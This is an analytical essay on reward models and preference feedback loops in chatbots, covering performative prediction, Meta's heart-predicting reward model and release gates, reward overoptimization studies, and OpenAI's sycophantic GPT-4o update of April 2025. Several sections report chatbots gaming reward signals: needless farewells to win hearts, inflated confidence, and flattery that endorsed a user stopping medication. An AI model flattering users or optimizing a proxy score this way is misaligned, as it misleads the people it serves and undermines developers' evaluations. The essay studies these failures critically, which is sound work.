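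Retraining settles down in this example because users respond only moderately. Perdomo and colleagues measure the response with a number ε. Changing the model by some amount may shift the distribution of data by at most ε times that amount. (They measure the shift by how much probability has to move and how far.) Two other numbers describe the loss. The first, γ, is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upward around its lowest point, and the second, β, is a maximum for how fast its slope can change as the model or the data change. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

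ε < γ/β

and each round shrinks the distance to that model to at most εβ/γ of what it was. With squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the limit is 1. In the tone example ε is 0.5, which is why the distance halves.

Above the limit, retraining can fail to settle. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, everyone's answer is 0 if the model's estimate is at least one half and 1 if it is lower, so retraining alternates between estimates of 1 and 0 forever. This could happen if users stopped wanting a cheerful chatbot once they had one, then wanted it again once it was gone.

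A stable model can have a higher error after deployment than another model would. In the tone example, the error of a prediction can be measured as its squared distance from 1 for a user who likes a cheerful tone and from 0 for one who doesn't. The stable estimate of 60% has an average error of 0.24. If the company instead predicted that everyone liked a cheerful tone, 80% would come to like it, and the average error would fall to 0.20 because users would be more alike. Ordinary retraining stops at 60%, but a team that kept adjusting its model to reduce the error measured after each release could end up at 100%.

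These conditions do not carry over directly to large neural networks, whose losses rarely have the required shape. Later work has relaxed the limit on how people respond. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of learning methods reaches stability no matter how the data depend on the model. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) aims to reach stability with few releases. It describes the stable outcome in such work as a mixture of models from which the company draws at random. But stability only means that the model fits people as they are after responding to it.

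*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop closer to the way chatbots learn. A model produces several candidates, a user picks one, and the next model trains on the picks. With two candidates, the choice follows the Bradley-Terry rule, so the user is more likely to pick the one they prefer but doesn't always do so. The user's taste then moves a little toward the average of what the new model produces. If the developer trains only on these picks, the model can end up producing a single kind of output, with users' taste matching it. Any kind can win if it starts with a large enough advantage. If the developer mixes in enough outside reference data at every round, the loop reaches the same outcome from any starting point. The paper assumes this drift in taste, and its experiments used small image generators and GPT-2,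 a language model from 2019.

### Evidence that users change

Whether this matters for AI products depends on how much real users adapt. The best experiments randomly assign people to different AI systems, or to either an AI system or a person, and then ask about their preferences.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with a person or an AI system. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant a human or AI partner for five minutes of text chat. The main analysis covered 944 people in two experiments, one with GPT-4o and one with Claude Opus 4.6. Only those who had chosen AI rated its support as better than a human's. But talking to AI made people more willing to choose it in the future, including those who had wanted a person. Because partners were assigned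 at random, this is good evidence that a single conversation can change a stated preference. It is weaker evidence about whether people would come to prefer AI to friends and family, because the human partners were other participants.

In a further study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to an AI system for five minutes a day over 28 days. Their preferences shifted toward AI and away from people, but only when the conversations turned personal. No group went without AI, so the study only compared kinds of conversation.

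*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial that randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to an AI system that affirmed their views, one that challenged them, a neutral one, or no AI. Those with AI discussed personal topics with it every other day, and rated how inclined they were to ask it for advice and how inclined they were to ask the people closest to them. On a seven-point scale, the gap between the two ratings was 0.37 points smaller in the affirming group than in the neutral group (Cohen's d, the difference between group averages divided by the typical spread within groups, was 0.19). The affirming group was also less satisfied with its social interactions than the neutral group, at 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 (d = 0.20).

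These effects are small. At d = 0.20, a randomly chosen person from one group would score above a randomly chosen person from the other about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. People in the affirming group spent no less time with others, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure. But the trial was large and preregistered, and three weeks is short compared with how long people use these products. In a separate experiment with 592 people, one conversation with the affirming AI made them expect that getting a friend, partner or relative to understand them would take more effort (d = 0.18).

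Other evidence is weaker or less direct. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalized chatbots, participants rated the chatbot as more competent and useful with each session and felt closer to it. This happened in every group, so personalization does not explain it. The participants' tastes may have changed, or they may have become better at using the chatbot, and the study cannot distinguish between the two. Wei and colleagues cite studies in which AI help changed the tone, vocabulary and meaning of people's writing and made different people's work more alike. But these changes appeared in text written with AI help, and a person can accept a suggested sentence without coming to prefer its style.

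Together, the experiments make it likely that some preferences move toward AI products. They do not show the full loop, in which a company retrains a preference model on users whom the earlier model changed. The 0.5 in the tone example is invented, and these trials give no reason to think the real figure is that large.

### When adaptation is learning

People's preferences also change because they learn from experience. Before the conversations in Shi and colleagues' experiments, participants on average expected a human partner to be more supportive than AI (d = 0.43) but also more judgmental (d = 0.71). Someone who expected little from the AI and then felt understood has a reason to choose it again. A preference model should track this change, since users formed their earlier tastes before they had tried the product.

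Experience can also correct a first impression. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) studied AI that tries to form a relationship with the user. Users found such AI most appealing in single interactions, which is when developers typically collect preference data, but they came to like more functional versions over time. The later preference seems the better guide here, and a reward model trained on first encounters would miss it.

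The results for affirming AI are harder to explain as learning. In one of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, people did not rate its practical advice and new perspectives as significantly better than the neutral system's (d = 0.07). In another, 500 people tried all three systems without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the affirming one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging system more often mentioned objective advice. Feeling understood has some value in itself, so the majority were not necessarily mistaken. But over the three weeks, the affirming AI did not make people feel better understood by others or more willing to recognize that they might be wrong.

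Learning and distortion look the same in the training data because in both cases a user picks A where they would have picked B a year earlier. Reference data do not distinguish them either. A company that keeps retraining on comparisons from 2022 has some protection against the lock-in that Wei and colleagues describe, but it also holds its chatbot to what people wanted before they had much experience with chatbots.

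## How reward models come to decide which version is trained and released

Companies often use the same reward model to train versions of a product and then to choose which one to release. But a version trained to score highly on that model will usually do so whether or not people like it.

Meta described this double use in its paper on the language model *Llama 2* (2023). The chat version went through five rounds of RLHF, and in each round the team first compared candidates by the scores of its latest reward models, "to save costs and increase iteration speed". People later evaluated only the major versions. The paper cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. As a precaution, the team also scored candidates with a more general reward model trained on public datasets. Because Meta's own reward model might favor Llama 2 over ChatGPT,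 the team repeated that comparison using OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge. Llama 2's win rate was lower with GPT-4, but still above 60%.

Two later papers from Meta follow reward models through both jobs and report how real users responded.

### A model that predicts hearts

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold one of its messages to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. About 0.1% of messages get one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model called P[Love] to predict which messages would get one.

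They admit that choosing such a signal often begins with "vibes", but they also checked whether hearts correlated with new users still being active in the second week. Users whose first-day ratio of hearts was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. These are correlations between users, and someone who already likes the product may both give hearts and come back.

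The training set had a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, a reply, and a label for whether the reply got a heart. Hearts are rare, so the researchers oversampled replies that got one until they made up 10% of the examples. This makes P[Love] scores much higher than the real rate of hearts, which doesn't matter when the scores are used only to compare versions. On later conversations, P[Love] had an AUROC of 0.85, which means that a random message with a heart scores higher than a random message without one 85% of the time.

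Han and colleagues tested whether a model that predicts hearts on single messages could also predict which version of a chatbot would get more of them. They took ten earlier versions that had each been through an A/B test, an experiment that randomly gives users one of two versions and compares what they do. They had each version answer the same 10,000 prompts and averaged its P[Love] scores. The correlation between these averages and the changes in heart reactions in the A/B tests was 0.95.

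The paper concludes that P[Love] is "highly useful for gating model releases". A gate is a rule that uses a score to decide whether a change is released, rejected or tested further. The researchers write that they could block any version that would reduce this sort of satisfaction "simply by checking P[Love] score". But they add that the gate should be used alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction following and safety, because P[Love] mainly captures positive tone.

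Ten versions are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. The usual method converts r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which is 1.83 for r = 0.95. The standard error of z is 1/√(10 − 3) ≈ 0.38, so the 95% interval for z runs from 1.09 to 2.57, which corresponds to correlations from 0.80 to 0.99. If scores and outcomes both follow bell curves, the probability that the score puts two randomly chosen versions in the right order is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, or 80% at a correlation of 0.80 and 95% at 0.99. A gate might therefore get anywhere from one comparison in twenty to one in five wrong, and it would do worse on versions that are nearly equal, as successive versions of a product often are. The calculation also treats the ten versions as independent, although each probably built on the one before.

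A more serious limit is that Meta had not trained any of the ten versions on P[Love]. Their scores differed for other reasons, such as new data or a different training recipe, and under those conditions a cheerful, satisfying chatbot tended to get both a higher score and more hearts. The 0.95 therefore describes how P[Love] performed as a test before anyone trained a model to score well on it.

### What training on hearts changed

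Han and colleagues then used P[Love], the reward model for hearts, as a training target. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 chatbot with separate reward models for helpfulness, safety and hearts, varying only the weight on P[Love]. At each step, the chatbot wrote four answers to a prompt, and training moved it toward the answer with the highest score. Each version then received at least a million prompts from real users in an A/B test.

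| Version | Weight on P[Love] | Average P[Love] score | Change in heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0.0221 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | 0.0260 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | 0.0293 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

At a baseline rate of 0.1%, a million prompts produce about 1,000 hearts. The moderate version got about 97 more, with a 95% interval of 7 to 187, so there was probably a gain, but its size is very uncertain. The aggressive version got about 280 more, which is a much clearer gain.

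P[Love] still put the three versions in the right order, although Meta had trained two of them to score well on it. A gate that used P[Love] alone would have chosen the aggressive version, which users gave the most hearts. But the moderate version's helpfulness score was about 4% lower than the baseline's, and the aggressive version's was 16% lower. Only gaps between such scores matter, so the drop is easier to interpret in points. If every answer had lost 0.25 points, then under the Bradley-Terry formula, people would choose the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. The helpfulness scores are also a proxy, because they too came from a reward model.

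The aggressive version had also learned to say goodbye. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people tend to give one at the end of a pleasant conversation. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, the aggressive version wished them a fantastic day and said "Bye!" again and again. Both versions trained on P[Love] also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

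So the reward model predicted hearts accurately, but hearts had become a worse measure of satisfaction. With the earlier versions, a heart on a farewell usually meant that the conversation before it had gone well. A chatbot that produces farewells on its own can get a heart without a good conversation. Comparing P[Love] with actual hearts, as the ten-version test did, cannot reveal this change.

The link to retention offers little reassurance either. A 28% increase on a base of 0.1% is 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to stay, and every ten percentage points raised the odds of retention by 8%, that increase would raise them by about 0.02%. Han and colleagues think the needless goodbyes may even reduce engagement in the long run. They preferred the moderate version and suggested that a later system could count P[Love] only when an answer also scores well on helpfulness.

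### Why the score keeps rising

Overoptimization means training against a proxy so hard that its score keeps rising while performance on the real goal stalls or gets worse. It is difficult to measure with people because each measurement needs many new human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the need for these judgments by replacing the people with a model.

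Gao and colleagues used one large reward model from the InstructGPT project as the "gold" standard, treating its scores as true by definition. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from these labels, just as reward models normally learn from people's labels. When the researchers then optimized a chatbot against the smaller models, its gold score rose at first and later fell, while its scores from the smaller models kept rising.

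They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the chatbot unchanged but has it write n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, so a larger n means harder optimization. To measure how far either method had moved the output from where it started, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for its square root, they found that the gold score followed

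best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how fast the true score improves at first, and β how much the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, choosing among 4 answers gives a true score of 0.67, and choosing among 100 gives 1.18. The score peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers and falls to 1.16 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted their results up to 60,000.

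Part of the explanation is ordinary selection. Suppose a score equals true quality plus independent noise, both following bell curves. If a team picks an answer because its score is high, the expected share of its lead that is real is

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If true quality and scoring error have equal variances, an answer that scores two points above average is, on average, only one point better. Similarly, a chatbot version picked from several because it has the highest noisy score is usually less good than it looks. This effect alone would never make true quality fall, since higher-scoring answers would still be somewhat better on average. The decline requires something more, such as types of answer that were rare in the training data and that the reward model scores far too high, of which the needless goodbyes are a mild example.

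Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A common safeguard, a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot, worked no better than stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

The problem persists without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a chatbot directly on people's choices and found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods. It used GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of truth. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the same pattern in RLHF, in these direct methods and in selection among finished answers.

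Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how much the amount of human data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the team allows, the achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. Letting the chatbot move further when data is scarce adds nothing and risks overoptimization, while a small K prevents some of the improvement that plentiful data would allow. A team should therefore let K grow in step with log M, which grows very slowly. When M rose 500-fold in the experiments, from 600 to 300,000, the square root of log M grew by only about 40%.

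The rule fitted the experiments closely, explaining 95 to 99% of the variation in the best score reached, though a plain logarithm fitted nearly as well for the smallest reward models. The labels again came from a large reward model instead of people. All these curves measure one model's errors against another model's scores, so a company that wants to know where its own product's quality peaks has to ask real users.

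### Version 12

Nie and colleagues describe 15 versions of Meta's social chatbots, the first seven from before the public launch in July 2024 and the other eight from after it. In each cycle, the team collected new conversations, retrained its reward models, trained a new chatbot against them and ran a seven-day A/B test. The test measured engagement breadth, which is how regularly the average user engaged with the chatbots during the week, and engagement depth, which is how much users engaged if they did so at all.

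Nie and colleagues also used the reward models that guided training to help evaluate the result. As precautions, they kept the evaluation conversations separate from the training ones and added a second reward model that reads both answers together, while the one used in reinforcement learning scores each answer alone. Before the launch, human raters preferred each new version to the previous one in 50.2 to 52.5% of comparisons. The reward models' figures for the same kind of comparison were 53.6 to 57.6%. Both showed improvement, but the reward models showed more. Training against the reward models could explain the gap, and so could inconsistent human raters, whose random errors would pull their result toward 50%.

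Seven of the eight versions after the launch increased engagement. Version 11, for example, raised breadth by 4.47% and depth by 18.2%. The exception was version 12, which left breadth almost unchanged (+0.05%) and reduced depth by 2.9% in the A/B test. This happened even though its reward-model win rate on users' conversations was 70.7%, well above the 50 to 65% typical of successful versions. On conversations from Meta's internal testing, its win rate was only 43.7%.

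Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed version 12 into kinds of answers that the reward model could not judge reliably. They now treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning sign, and they want the win rate to stay below 65% (70% elsewhere in the paper), ideally around 60%. A high score, which usually helps a version pass, can now make it suspect. Versions 13 to 15 kept to the rule and engagement rose again, with version 14 gaining 8.8% in breadth.

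The rule is sensible, but it rests on one failure among eight launches, which is too little evidence to tell whether the ceiling should be 65% or 68%. It is also not certain what went wrong with version 12. The team links its drop in engagement to a jump in emoji use, but emoji use had also jumped in version 11, one of the most successful versions. And if developers now adjust training until the win rate is 60%, that figure may become less informative than it was when nobody aimed for it.

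A gate of this kind also needs a recently trained reward model. Nie and colleagues tested each reward model on comparisons collected after its training. The model from September 2024 agreed with annotators on 60.8% of that month's comparisons from live chats, but on only 50.3% of October's, which is about chance. On comparisons from stored conversations, its accuracy fell from 72.5% to 57.2%. Retraining with the October data raised accuracy on that month's comparisons to 64.4% for live chats and 72.1% for stored conversations. The chatbot, its users and the questions put to annotators were all changing, so a reward model that worked for one version could be nearly useless for the next.

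### Annotators or users

The two Meta papers differ on whose preferences should count. Han and colleagues argue that expert annotators apply rules written by researchers and may not share ordinary users' priorities, so a company should learn from what its users do. Nie and colleagues used trained annotators' choices as the main reward for chatbots with millions of users.

As an alternative, the team built models that predicted whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, add a heart, press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or write a comment. It found them unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning, for reasons consistent with the P[Love] results. Users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to the clarifying question before it, so a model that predicted thumbs-up favored long answers over questions. Users also tended to press the button at the end of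 a conversation, when pleasantries are common, and the paper connects this to the flattery that OpenAI had to correct in ChatGPT. Some topics attract more positive reactions, so a model can score well by recognizing the topic. A reaction may also be a response to an earlier message. After version 12, the team used such models only to help choose training examples.

The advantage of using annotators is that the company can control what they see. It can show them two answers to the same message, remove pairs that differ greatly in length or number of emojis, and ask a direct question. Users who press a heart have seen only one answer, in a conversation the company did not design. But annotators' judgments are also noisy. Nie and colleagues had three people label each pair. On pairs where all three agreed, training raised the standard reward model's accuracy from 67% to 71%. When they used one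 randomly chosen label per pair, as a team with only single labels would have to, they measured an improvement of about one percentage point at most.

The disagreement is smaller than it appears, because the annotators were asked which answer was more engaging. They were in effect predicting users' responses, and the A/B test then checked whether the chatbot trained on those predictions engaged people. In both projects the final judgment came from users, but only through their reactions and the time they spent, neither of which measures whether a conversation was good for the person who had it.

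### Fixing one bias can strengthen another

A team that finds its reward model favoring long answers or goodbyes will naturally try to correct the score, but the correction can cause other problems. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with an open reward model and subtracted points for length. The average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (word fragments), as intended. But the model's average expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a team that ran only a multiple-choice test would have missed the damage. The same training without the length penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

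Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution. Reward models tend to favor several features at once, such as length, confidence and agreement with the user. Reducing the reward for one leaves the others as the easiest way to a higher score. In this case, length and confidence were also connected, because hedges add words, so a penalty on length discourages hedging.

The paper also proves that the usual tests of a corrected reward model cannot show whether the correction will improve the chatbot trained with it. Developers run these tests on a fixed set of prompts and answers, checking, for example, how often the reward model picks the better answer. Lamparth and colleagues construct four cases in which the reward model, the correction and every result on the fixed set are identical, and only the chatbot that enters training differs. In the first, the correction works, and in the second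 it works but strengthens a different bias. In the other two, the trained chatbot gets worse, either because another bias takes over or because the correction removed something useful. No statistic from the fixed set can distinguish these cases, even if the true quality of every answer in it is known, because training leads the chatbot to write new answers that the set does not contain.

The remedy is to train a chatbot on the corrected score, or at least select answers with it, and then examine the results. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two starting models and tracking length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness. They surveyed 30 published works on such corrections, and none reported enough to show that its correction had removed one bias without strengthening another. They also retested a 2025 correction that nearly eliminated the overall link between score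 and length. With one of five reward models, selecting answers by the corrected score lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 3.6 percentage points.

Some benchmark builders have begun to check how a reward model's test results relate to its effect as a training target, which accuracy on a fixed set doesn't show. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, introduces a benchmark containing 16,038 human preferences from a public chatbot leaderboard and compares its measures with the quality of chatbots trained on the reward models.

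Not all such biases come from the reward model. Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the text before their reward model scored it, so emojis could not affect the score. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, so the team also had to clean up the training prompts.

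### An evaluator outside training

An organization can also avoid the double use by judging versions with a model that is kept out of training. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes such an evaluator for a conversational assistant at Meta. It is meant to predict the results of A/B tests before they run.

The evaluator has each candidate version answer the same 4,832 conversation openings, which a language model helped select because a good assistant and a weak one would probably answer them differently. A classifier then estimates from each answer how likely the user would be to start another session within six hours. Finally, a formula fitted to past experiments converts the difference between the candidate's average score and the current version's into a predicted change in engagement. If the uncertainty range of that prediction includes zero,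 the evaluator doesn't judge either version better.

Li and colleagues compared predictions with outcomes for 489 pairs of versions from 27 experiments. The best evidence comes from the last 113 pairs, in eight experiments that ran after they had frozen the formula. The evaluator made 75 predictions of an improvement or decline on these pairs. The A/B tests confirmed 58 of them and found no clear effect in the other 17, a precision of 77.3%. The tests found 68 clear effects in total, so the evaluator missed 10, a recall of 85.3%. The F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 81.1%. The evaluator never predicted an improvement where the test found a decline, or the reverse. The classifier's raw score, without the formula, got the direction wrong 31 times and had an F1 of 34.3%.

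Most of the difference between the raw score and the formula comes from knowing whether the candidate belongs to a higher, lower or equal tier of model capability. On the 35 pairs from different tiers, the raw score tended to point the wrong way, and the formula corrected it, raising F1 from 3.0% to 97.1%. On the 78 pairs from the same tier, F1 rose only from 63.0% to 66.7%, which could be due to chance. Meta uses the evaluator mainly to choose among checkpoints (saved stages of a training run) and system prompts (standing instructions to the assistant), and most of those comparisons are within one tier. For these, precision is 59.5% (25 of 42 calls were confirmed), which is useful for deciding what to test first but far from enough to replace the test.

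The researchers acknowledge that, although they fixed the predictions in advance, they chose how to analyze them after seeing the outcomes. They studied only candidates that reached an A/B test, so they cannot say how many good ones the evaluator would have screened out. They also note that a user may come back within six hours because the assistant was useful or because it was not. They write that "engagement is not user welfare" and that the evaluator "should inform human review, not automatic launch decisions".

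Keeping the classifier out of training removes the strongest optimization against its score, but not all of it. A team that scores 50 system prompts and tests the top three is still selecting for prompts the classifier overrates as well as for good ones, as in best-of-n sampling. This effect should be much weaker than that of thousands of training steps against the same score.

### The case for a gate

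Capacity for A/B tests is limited. Meta typically gave each version of its social chatbots 10% of traffic for a week, so a control and nine candidates would have used all of it. A training run can produce far more checkpoints than that, and real people have to use every candidate in a live test. Someone has to choose which versions to test, and without a score they must rely on intuition or whatever other evaluation is available. Li and colleagues compared their evaluator with five others used in the same program, a mix of machine judges and rule-based checks. On 157 pairs of versions, their evaluator had an F1 of 72.4%, while the best of the other five had 46.7% and one had zero. Teams were consulting those five even though they may have been built to measure something other than engagement.

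Reward models have also performed better in production than their failures suggest. Seven of eight launches of Meta's social chatbots improved engagement, and the development process relied on reward models throughout. P[Love] correctly ranked three versions by heart reactions, even though Meta had trained two of them to score well on it. The A/B test that revealed version 12's failure itself measures only engagement, so a gate should be judged against the imperfect tests it would replace or supplement.

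Gates are probably more reliable for rejecting versions than for approving them, at least when the score was also the training target. Training pushes the score up, so a high score may reflect either quality or overoptimization. If the score falls despite this, overoptimization can't be the reason, and something has probably gone wrong. Han and colleagues' proposal to block versions that lower P[Love] is safer in this respect than releasing whichever version scores highest.

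But Li and colleagues note that a gate might discard a version that helps a small group, such as speakers of a less common language, while hardly changing average engagement. They recommend sending the lowest-ranked candidates to human reviewers instead of rejecting them automatically. The A/B test can still catch a version that the gate wrongly approves, as it did with version 12, but a wrongly rejected version never reaches a test, so the company's records won't show the mistake.

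## When scores and human testers disagree: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

At Meta, a live test revealed problems with version 12, which the reward model had rated highly, but live tests can miss failures too. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update had done well in automated evaluations and A/B tests, although some of the company's expert testers thought something was wrong with it. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a fault AI researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished.

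Most of what outsiders know about the decision comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) add details in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

### The review before launch

OpenAI ran offline evaluations that scored each new version's answers to fixed sets of prompts on mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Safety evaluations mainly checked whether a malicious user could get dangerous help from it. Experienced model designers also held long conversations with it, which staff called "vibe checks". They judged it partly by taste and partly against the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. If the version still looked promising, a small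 number of users tried it in an A/B test, which recorded their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between two answers shown side by side, and their patterns of use.

OpenAI describes only its safety evaluations as able to block a launch, and it used some of those, the tests for hallucination (made-up facts) and deception, more to track progress than to block releases. The company had no rule for what to do if expert testers objected, so someone had to decide each time how much weight to give their opinion.

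According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o for the April update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, the return rate had become an important measure for the product team.

### A reward for pleasing users

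OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and their relative weights affect how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, much as Meta had added one for hearts. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave the model fresher data. OpenAI believes that each change looked beneficial when tested separately, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

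As an invented example, suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.20 points above a flattering one, and two changes to the training each shift the scores by 0.12 points in favor of the flattering answer. Either change alone leaves the frank answer ahead by 0.08 points, but together they put the flattering answer ahead by 0.04, so training pushes the model toward flattery.

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI had trained a reward model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this model was too easy to over-optimize. He also quotes John Schulman, who co-authored the overoptimization study described earlier and suspects that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Someone who asks about their own business plan has a stake in hearing that it is brilliant, which an outside annotator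 does not have.

The new signal also made the A/B test less independent than it looked, because OpenAI had just trained the model to get thumbs-up ratings, which the test counted.

### Launch and rollback

According to OpenAI, the company could either release a version that had done well on the evaluations and A/B tests or hold it back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

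The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users quickly complained. One had mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects more worrying user reports, in which the chatbot endorsed a decision to stop taking medication. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a full rollback that took about 24 hours.

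The version OpenAI restored, known as GG, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. But GG had also measured better at mathematics, science and coding than the version before it, and OpenAI knowingly kept some of the sycophancy because it did not want to give up those gains.

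### Did the scores overrule the testers?

Many commentators concluded that OpenAI had put measured approval ahead of human judgment. The programmer Willison (2025) wrote that the biggest miss was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. Lambert thinks the decision came naturally to people whose job is to improve benchmark scores. He estimates that a lab has hundreds of signals to check before a release, and with so many it is easy to assume that they cover everything.

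OpenAI's own description of the choice supports this view, but how strongly depends on what the testers said. OpenAI says the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy in hands-on testing. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and others said the model "felt" slightly off. A company that stopped every launch over such concerns would release very little. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a much more specific objection. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them that the team had found HH off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

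The two accounts may both be true, since people could have discussed the problem on Slack without recording it as a finding of the formal tests. OpenAI also acknowledges that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". If the testers had named the fault, OpenAI overruled a correct diagnosis, but if they had only a feeling, OpenAI's review failed to turn it into something the company could check, for example by asking the testers for the conversations that bothered them. The journalists' sources spoke months later, when everyone knew what had gone wrong, and OpenAI had an interest in making the warning sound vague. Georgetown Law asks who approved the update and what internal reports existed, but neither account includes that information.

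### Users against testers

The A/B tests also recorded human judgment. Users preferred HH, a few employees did not, and OpenAI went with the users. An article in ISPR's *Perils of presence* describes this as a small group of experts losing to a broader group of general users. On this view, OpenAI chose between two groups of people rather than deferring to a machine, and it would have had to justify favoring its own designers' taste over its customers' preferences.

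This is correct but incomplete. The testers had absorbed a company document about good behavior, and nobody had chosen them to represent the public. Many people also like being agreed with, as Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment with unlabeled systems showed.

The A/B test recorded only users' reactions to single answers and how often they came back. OpenAI inferred what users wanted from that, without asking them whether they wanted a flattering chatbot. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. That explanation is incomplete if HH also did better on daily returns, as the Times reported. But people may come back every day to a chatbot that always takes their side. In a month-long study by OpenAI and MIT, the people who used ChatGPT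 most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use did not necessarily cause those outcomes, but it is poor evidence that someone is doing well.

Averaging over users also makes it hard to detect serious harm to a few of them. In a sample of conversations from after August 2025, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. At that rate, a test group of 100,000 people would include about 70 such users. HH could have been dangerous for all 70 without lowering the average, as long as the others liked it slightly more.

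The public reaction does not show what most users wanted either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that the users who hated the update were OpenAI's most vocal. Like expert testers, people who complain on social media are not a random sample, and the majority may have kept liking HH until it was withdrawn.

### The missing measure

OpenAI's launch review had no evaluation for sycophancy, although its Model Spec already discouraged it and its rival Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI was studying related issues such as emotional reliance, but that research was not yet part of the review. This gap largely explains why the offline results looked good, since none of them measured sycophancy. It also meant that the experts who felt uneasy about the model had no score to set against the good results.

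A sycophancy score might still not have stopped the launch. OpenAI measured hallucination and deception, but mostly used the results to track trends. For a sycophancy score to matter, the company would have had to decide in advance how much flattery was too much, and then keep to that limit even when a popular version exceeded it.

OpenAI did not know how bad the problem was because it had no measure of it, and it launched the update anyway because it had no rule for handling the testers' objections. Users and testers did disagree, but OpenAI could not have resolved this by counting the people on each side, because the A/B test and the vibe check assessed different things.

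### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In its May account, OpenAI promised six changes:

- to approve behavior explicitly at each launch, and to treat problems with it as grounds for blocking
- to add an opt-in "alpha" test for some releases
- to give hands-on testing more weight
- to improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests
- to measure better how well models follow the Model Spec
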